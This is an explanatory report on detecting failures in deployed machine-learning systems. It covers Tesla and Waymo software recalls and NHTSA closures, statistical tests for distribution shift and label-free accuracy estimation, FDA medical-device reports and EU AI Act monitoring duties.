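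Cars without the update are often a poor comparison group. By May 2024, about 90% of the recalled Teslas had the new software, and the rest may have been rarely driven or had no internet connection. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which cars get an update first, then comparing the two groups for a few weeks. Withholding a fix from half the fleet is hard to defend if strong evidence already supports it, but more reasonable if nobody knows whether it works.

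Tesla's one-week suspensions remove inattentive drivers from Autopilot, so crashes per Autopilot mile could fall even if those drivers crashed just as often while driving manually. An evaluation should also count their manual miles.

Even a perfectly matched comparison needs a lot of driving. Suppose a fleet hits a gate once every 2 million miles and an update halves that rate. Let $\mu_0$ be the expected number of collisions before the update and $\mu_1 = \mu_0/2$ the number over the same distance afterwards. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{1/\mu_0 + 1/\mu_1}$, which equals $\sqrt{3/\mu_0}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the logarithm of 2 has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

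$$\ln 2 = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{3}{\mu_0}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu_0 = 3\left(\frac{2.8}{\ln 2}\right)^2 \approx 49$$

The test needs about 49 collisions before the update and 25 after it, which means 98 million miles of driving in each period. In an investigation, NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week. At that pace, each period would last 49 weeks, and few companies would leave their driving software otherwise unchanged for that long.

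The assumed rate is made up but plausible. Waymo's 16 known collisions all happened before its system had driven 100 million miles, so the real rate was probably at least one per 6 million miles.

| Event | Assumed rate before the update | Miles needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 per 20,000 miles | About 1 million |
| Collision with a gate | 1 per 2 million miles | 98 million |
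| FSD crash in reduced visibility | 3 per billion miles | About 16 billion |

The last row uses the illustrative rate from the earlier discussion of the nine FSD crashes. Counting only miles in fog and glare would make the comparison fairer, but the comparison would still need 49 crashes. Crash counts therefore can't evaluate Tesla's visibility update in a reasonable time, so ODI has to rely on tests and on more frequent events, such as near misses or late alerts. Counts of these events are useful only if they drop for the same reason that crashes do. For example, an update that made the car brake more smoothly would reduce sudden stops without necessarily preventing a crash.

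Confirming that a remedy has eliminated a problem takes far less driving. If the fleet still had one collision per 2 million miles, it would have only a 5% chance of driving 6 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet drives that far in three weeks, so three weeks without a collision would be good evidence of an improvement, though not that the problem was permanently fixed.

### Updates issued before a recall, or without one

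Waymo finished updating its cars four and a half months before it filed the gates-and-chains recall. It also finished the repairs before filing the recall for cars that passed stopped school buses. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025) lists 3,067 systems, all repaired by 17 November 2025, and a recall report received on 8 December.

Manufacturers are right to value this speed. If Waymo had held back the update until it had filed the paperwork, its cars would have driven for months with software it knew made them more likely to hit gates. But a company can release an update immediately and still file promptly, so the need for speed doesn't justify reporting much later or not at all.

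Critics worry that an update without a recall can hide a defect. In a recall, the manufacturer must describe the defect publicly, and it usually must also notify owners and report how many vehicles have received the remedy. The recall also gives ODI a specific remedy to investigate if crashes continue. Federal law requires a recall once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, so a company can avoid all of this by calling the same change a routine improvement.

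Tesla had released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic must turn. NHTSA had pointed out both problems before the recall. In its letter about RQ24009, it asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall, how many crashes they had prevented, and whether Tesla would file a recall for them. The hydroplaning question is a good one because lost traction accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes behind the defect case, yet none of the five parts of the remedy deals with it directly.

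Frequent software updates also complicate the evidence. An investigator testing a car with current software may be unable to reproduce a failure from two releases ago, and a year's crash count can combine several versions. In its July 2026 letter on reduced visibility, NHTSA asked which updates each crashed car had. Manufacturers could make such questions easier to answer by keeping every released version runnable until ODI closes the case.

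### Two closures in 2026

ODI closed two Tesla investigations in 2026 after software updates and without a recall. One concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move their car around a car park with a phone app. Electrek reports that ODI found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among about 2.59 million vehicles. Almost all the crashes caused only minor property damage, and none injured anyone.

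Two of the incidents closely resemble the allegation against FSD. According to EVWire's *NHTSA closes Tesla Actually Smart Summon ASS investigation*, snow had partly or fully blocked the front cameras, and the system didn't detect the blockage. Tesla sent out six updates during the case. The last, on 20 November 2025, added object detections from a separate neural network, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* lists better detection of blocked cameras among the changes.

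NHTSA closed the case in April because the incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had made the fixes. The total of 159 incidents can't show how well the last update worked, but the damage was slight enough that NHTSA could reasonably close the case without knowing. The same reasoning wouldn't justify closing a case about a car that fails to detect a blocked camera at 70 mph, because a crash at that speed could be severe.

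The other closure, in July, ended a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in about 695,000 Teslas. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard. Reports had fallen from 300 when the case opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The 300 reports may not cover exactly one year, but the later decline is too steep to be chance.

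The cause of the decline is less certain. The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* notes that it coincided with two firmware updates in early 2022 and with Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone. Owners may also have complained less once the publicity faded or they got used to the braking. ODI could close a low-hazard case without separating these explanations, but an engineer would need to know whether the updates or the removal of radar reduced the false braking before trying either in another car.

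## Detecting distribution shift in deployed machine-learning systems

ODI opened its driving investigations after crashes or complaints. The operator of a machine-learning system can often notice a distribution shift sooner, because it has every input and confidence score as soon as the model runs. The operator must wait longer for the correct answers. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

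Statisticians have methods for each of these kinds of data. They can detect a change too small to show in any one item because they compare batches of hundreds or thousands, while the monitors described earlier check a single image on the road. A regulator can use these statistical methods if it can get the data.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data differ by more than chance would explain. One batch might come from the data used to validate the model and the other from last week's use. Images contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the operator usually reduces each one to a short list of features first.

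Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that Gretton and colleagues set out in full in 2012, starts with a measure of how similar two items are, such as $k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$. This is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. With $m$ old items $x$ and $n$ new items $x'$, the operator calculates

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j)$$

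The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between the batches. If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2(0.55) = 0.12. To judge whether that is large, the operator pools the items, splits them at random into two new batches, and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

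The other common test trains a classifier to tell old items from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, developed an idea that they trace to a 2003 paper by Friedman. The operator labels old items 0 and new items 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy $\hat t$ on the remaining $n$ items. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$. The test statistic is therefore

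$$z = \frac{\hat t - 0.5}{\sqrt{1/(4n)}}$$

If the classifier is right about 55% of 1,000 held-out images, $z$ is about 3.2. A value that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the 5% level would detect a shift of this size 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out images, but only 26% of the time with 100. The classifier's results can also help identify what has changed, since the images it labels as new with the most confidence may all show, for example, a low sun.

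In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared tests for distribution shift on two datasets of small images, which they altered with noise, rotation and other changes. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each of the model's output scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
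| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Trained classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method uses scores the deployed model already produces, so it doesn't need a new model. With 10,000 images, it detected 86% of shifts that affected every image but only 66% of those that affected one in ten. It would probably miss a dust storm that affected one image in 1,000 unless the operator tested images from dusty places separately.

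A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but the model classified both kinds accurately.

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of test. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for a simulated month on census records, with and without a gradual change in people's ages. The population stability index, a measure popular with banks, gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, probably because a change in one feature barely affects a distance calculated from all 14. The trained classifier raised an alarm on at most 46% of the days with a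 shift, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, did so on up to 90%.

That ranking comes from one dataset and one kind of change, which suits tests that check one feature at a time, so it may not apply to images. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

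A two-sample test doesn't give the model's accuracy. The obvious estimate is the model's average confidence, but many models are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a ranking of items by confidence. The operator first finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of validation items with scores below it equals the model's known error rate:

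$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)<t] = \text{error rate on validation data}$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the confidence score for item $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The operator then keeps $t$ fixed and estimates the error rate as the share of new items that score below $t$.

For example, if a model gets 10% of its validation items wrong, the method sets the threshold so that 10% of all validation items fall below it. If 28% of new items fall below the same threshold, the model's estimated accuracy has dropped from 90% to 72%. The method assumes only that the share of items below the threshold still equals the share the model gets wrong as the data change, even if they aren't the same items.

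The estimate can be badly misleading for an object detector, because an object the detector missed has no score. Suppose the new items are 1,000 boxes that the detector drew around what it classified as vehicles and pedestrians. An estimate of 72% means that about 720 boxes are correct. If the road contained 1,200 vehicles and pedestrians, the detector found only 60% of them, and the other 480 cannot be inferred from the scores.

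Garg and colleagues tested ATC on altered photographs, satellite images, product reviews and other data. On most datasets, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. On artificially corrupted photographs, the model's average confidence differed from its true accuracy by 8.5 points even after recalibration, compared with 2.5 to 4.9 points for ATC's estimates. ATC's error rose to roughly 7 to 18 points when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of thing, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. This is worrying for driving, where a perception system may encounter familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck.

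Later work has improved ATC without removing this weakness. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Over 197 shifts in photographs and images of skin lesions, this cut ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the average error across several methods fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

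Li and colleagues also estimated sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model finds, which matters more than accuracy when a missed case is dangerous. Their class-specific methods were off by 15 points on average.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared two ways to estimate a radar detector's error rate. The better one uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. That would be accurate enough to detect a large drop in performance, but not a rise in errors from 5% to 10%.

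### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

Every method for estimating accuracy on new, unlabelled data relies on an assumption about what has changed. Garg and colleagues proved that this accuracy can be calculated only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together determine $p(y \mid x)$, the correct answer for each input, which they don't do without further assumptions.

Consider an invented hospital model that flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients in the validation data, 100 have sepsis. The model flags 80 of these and 90 of the other 900, so its accuracy is 89%. Some months later, it flags 310 of every 1,000 patients instead of 170. At least two explanations fit this number exactly:

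| What changed | Healthy patients flagged | Sepsis cases missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis is now three times as common, and the model flags the same share of sick and healthy patients as before | 70 | 60 | 87% |
| More patients resemble sepsis cases, but a flagged patient is no more likely to have sepsis than before | 164 | 17 | 82% |

The first explanation calls for more doctors and the second for a better model. Flags alone can't distinguish the two, however many are examined.

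Some changes do not alter the inputs. After the change to the move-over law in the earlier example, a two-sample test would find no difference and ATC would still estimate the old accuracy, even if the car were now wrong every time it passed a stopped car with hazard lights on.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It addresses the harder case in which the population changes while the data also become less reliable. For example, a manufacturer could easily change camera suppliers just as winter starts.

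### Labelling the right items

People therefore have to label some new data. Labelling all of it is usually too expensive, and a random sample contains few examples of rare conditions. Suppose a detector performs as follows:

| Condition | Share of driving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 98% |
| Glare | 4% | 90% |
| Dust | 1% | 60% |
| **All** | **100%** | **97.3%** |

A random sample of 1,000 images would include about ten with dust, giving a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for dust. Investigators could hardly tell a poor detector from a good one. Sampling 300 images from each of the three conditions reduces the margin for dust to less than 6 points and requires only 900 labels. Investigators then calculate overall accuracy by weighting each condition's result by its share of driving. A simple average of all 900 labels would give 83%, but dust would count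 for a third of that average when it makes up only about 1% of driving.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead labelling the items that the trained classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model's answers on those. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. The method finds problems quickly, but it can't give the overall error rate because it deliberately selects the most unusual items. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) warns more generally that ignoring unlabelled items biases an accuracy estimate unless the labels are missing at random.

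Labellers should also review items that the model didn't flag. For a car, that means looking for pedestrians in frames where the detector drew no boxes. This is slow, but it is the only direct way to count the objects the detector missed.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Operators usually check a deployed model every day or every week, but ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. Over 30 daily runs on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

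Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that avoids this problem and ignores harmless shifts. The operator chooses a tolerable increase in the error rate, $\varepsilon$, and calculates an upper limit $U$ for the model's error rate on validation data. After each new label, the operator recalculates a lower limit $L_t$ for the error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when

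$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the formula for $L_t$ keeps the chance of ever raising an alarm below a chosen value, such as 5%, no matter how often the operator checks. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of simulated fog to photographs. Only the heaviest fog consistently pushed the model's error rate beyond a tolerance of 5 points.

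Their test needs correct answers, though these may arrive late. A simpler version, based on the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, needs only a count of incidents. Suppose an operator expects one incident a month and wants to know whether the rate has doubled. After $T$ months and $n$ incidents, the operator divides the probability of that count at two a month by its probability at one a month:

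$$\frac{e^{-2T}(2T)^n/n!}{e^{-T}T^n/n!} = 2^n e^{-T}$$

If the rate is still one a month, this ratio has an average of 1 at any time, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The operator can therefore raise an alarm when the logarithm of the ratio reaches the logarithm of 20:

$$n\ln 2 - T \geq \ln 20 \approx 3.0$$

| Months since the start | Incidents needed for an alarm | Expected at the normal rate | Expected at double the rate |
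|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 22 | 12 | 24 |

Triggering the alarm by month six takes 13 incidents. An operator who had planned a single test at month six would need only 11, but the alarm's threshold is higher because the operator can check at any time. If the incident rate doubles at the start, the alarm goes off after about eight months on average.

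Eight months is too slow if each incident injures someone. The alarm comes much sooner if the same calculation uses a more common event, such as a late warning or a driver having to brake hard. If 20 of these normally happen each month, a doubling would set off the alarm in about 12 days. An operator could then find the problem before anyone is hurt, provided that the common event shares a cause with the injuries.

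$T$ should also measure exposure instead of calendar time. If a fleet that averages one incident a month doubles its mileage, the expected number rises to two, so $T$ has to increase by two each month. Otherwise the test will flag the extra incidents as an increase in risk, even if the rate per mile has not changed.

A long good record can delay the detection of a new problem. During a normal year, the left side of the alarm formula falls to about −3.7, and a doubling after that takes around 17 months to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any test crosses its limit. With a new test each month at the 5% level, false alarms occur at most once every 20 months on average.

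Tests of a model's average error since deployment have a similar weakness. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another four months to reach 15%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of running average. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) avoids the wait for labels by tracking estimates of the model's error, but those estimates depend on assumptions, as ATC's do.

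Recent comparisons of these methods are hard to interpret. In *What Changed?* (2026), a sequential test produced no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect a change. The researchers designed both the test and the benchmark, which used simple artificial data. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that researchers don't agree on what counts as a detection. If a detector raises five alarms after one change, some researchers ignore the last four and others count them as false, so a detector that looks reliable in one study can look useless in another.

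### Reports on medical AI

Medicine is a good test of whether the methods used on cars work elsewhere, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long collected reports of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 machine-learning devices. Most of the reports involve two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. They also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports. This doesn't match their table, in which the four largest product categories contain 82%, but the reports are clearly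 concentrated in a few products.

Those products aren't necessarily dangerous. Their makers may report more diligently or have more customers, much as Tesla's data connection adds to its crash count. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* likewise concludes that underreporting makes it impossible to tell from the database how common a problem is.

The reports also lack details needed to detect a distribution shift. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Without a place or date, an investigator can't tell whether a model started failing at one hospital after it bought a new scanner. The categories used to describe problems are also a poor fit. About 91% of the reports describe a "malfunction", a term that suits a broken pump but not a model that has become less accurate for older patients,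 since that model may be running as designed. The international coding system used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has 27 main categories of device problem, with only one for all software faults.

Some labels are also wrong. Two reports record a death, but in both cases the family member who called the company didn't blame the device.

The best-known case of a medical model that stopped working properly after deployment came to light at a hospital, not through this database. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning model made by Epic Systems because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021.

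A two-sample test on patients' records would probably have detected that change within days, because the new patients differed so much from the old ones. But it couldn't have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the hospital faced the same ambiguity as in the invented example and needed doctors to review charts.

### Monitoring and incident duties in the EU AI Act

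The EU's AI Act goes further than the FDA's reporting rules or NHTSA's Standing General Order by requiring suppliers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. These systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Suppliers must also report serious incidents to national authorities.

| | Standing General Order | FDA device reporting | EU AI Act |
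|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Certain crashes with the system engaged | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | Five days for severe crashes | Usually 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed | 15 days, ten for a death, two for widespread breaches or critical infrastructure |
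| In force for the systems it covers | Yes | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties to monitor performance and report incidents apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they should start on the same dates.

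The European Commission published draft guidance for companies on reporting serious AI incidents on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, but it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments to the EU AI Act also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role. The office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive some serious incident reports.

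These duties mostly do not apply to cars. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. For cars, the Commission does this when it writes vehicle rules. A perception failure in Europe would still be reported under the vehicle regulations described earlier.

The monitoring duty may be more useful for finding shifts than the incident duty. A company has to report an incident once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. A gradual fall in accuracy may never produce an event that anyone can link to the system. A good monitoring plan would find the fall first, but the Act doesn't say which tests to run or how large a fall is acceptable. A supplier could comply with a yearly average that hides a failure in one hospital or one group of applicants.

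### An investigation sequence for other systems

The steps that ODI and other investigators follow for cars can be adapted to many other systems. For a hospital's sepsis model, they would look like this:

1. **Reports with conditions attached.** Staff record the ward, the date, the software version and the source of the patient's measurements, because a shift often affects only one of these.
2. **A case definition.** Investigators might count any patient who developed sepsis without an alert in the previous six hours.
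3. **Exposure.** They find out how many patient-days the model covered on each ward.
4. **An audit of the detector.** Doctors review a random sample of patients from each ward, including those who never set off an alert.
5. **Replay.** Engineers run the stored measurements through the version in use at the time, then through other versions, to see whether the data or the software changed.
6. **A test of the remedy.** The hospital tries the new version on patients and wards that the developers didn't use, and then checks whether missed cases become rarer.

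The fourth step is harder in a hospital than on a road. When an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, so the correct alert looks like a false alarm. Investigators would need to compare patients whose doctors saw the alert with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

The sequence also depends on someone noticing an incident. A car crash has a time, a place and usually a police report, but a lending model's errors are harder to notice. If a shift in the data causes the model to wrongly reject 7% of 10,000 good applicants instead of 5%, 200 more people are denied a loan, and they can't tell that the model was at fault. Few will complain, so almost no incidents will be noticed. The lender can't easily check its mistakes either, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could get these missing labels by approving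 a small random sample of applicants the model would reject and recording how many repay, though this costs money.

Missing records, like the Ford's missing detections in the San Antonio crash, can leave the cause of a failure unknown even when the harm is obvious. Operators of other systems may delete inputs to protect privacy, or use a model hosted by another company that withdraws old versions. Either would prevent investigators from rerunning the same model on the same inputs.

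The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden failure, but an operator that deletes its logs after that will have lost the earliest evidence of a decline that took a year to detect.
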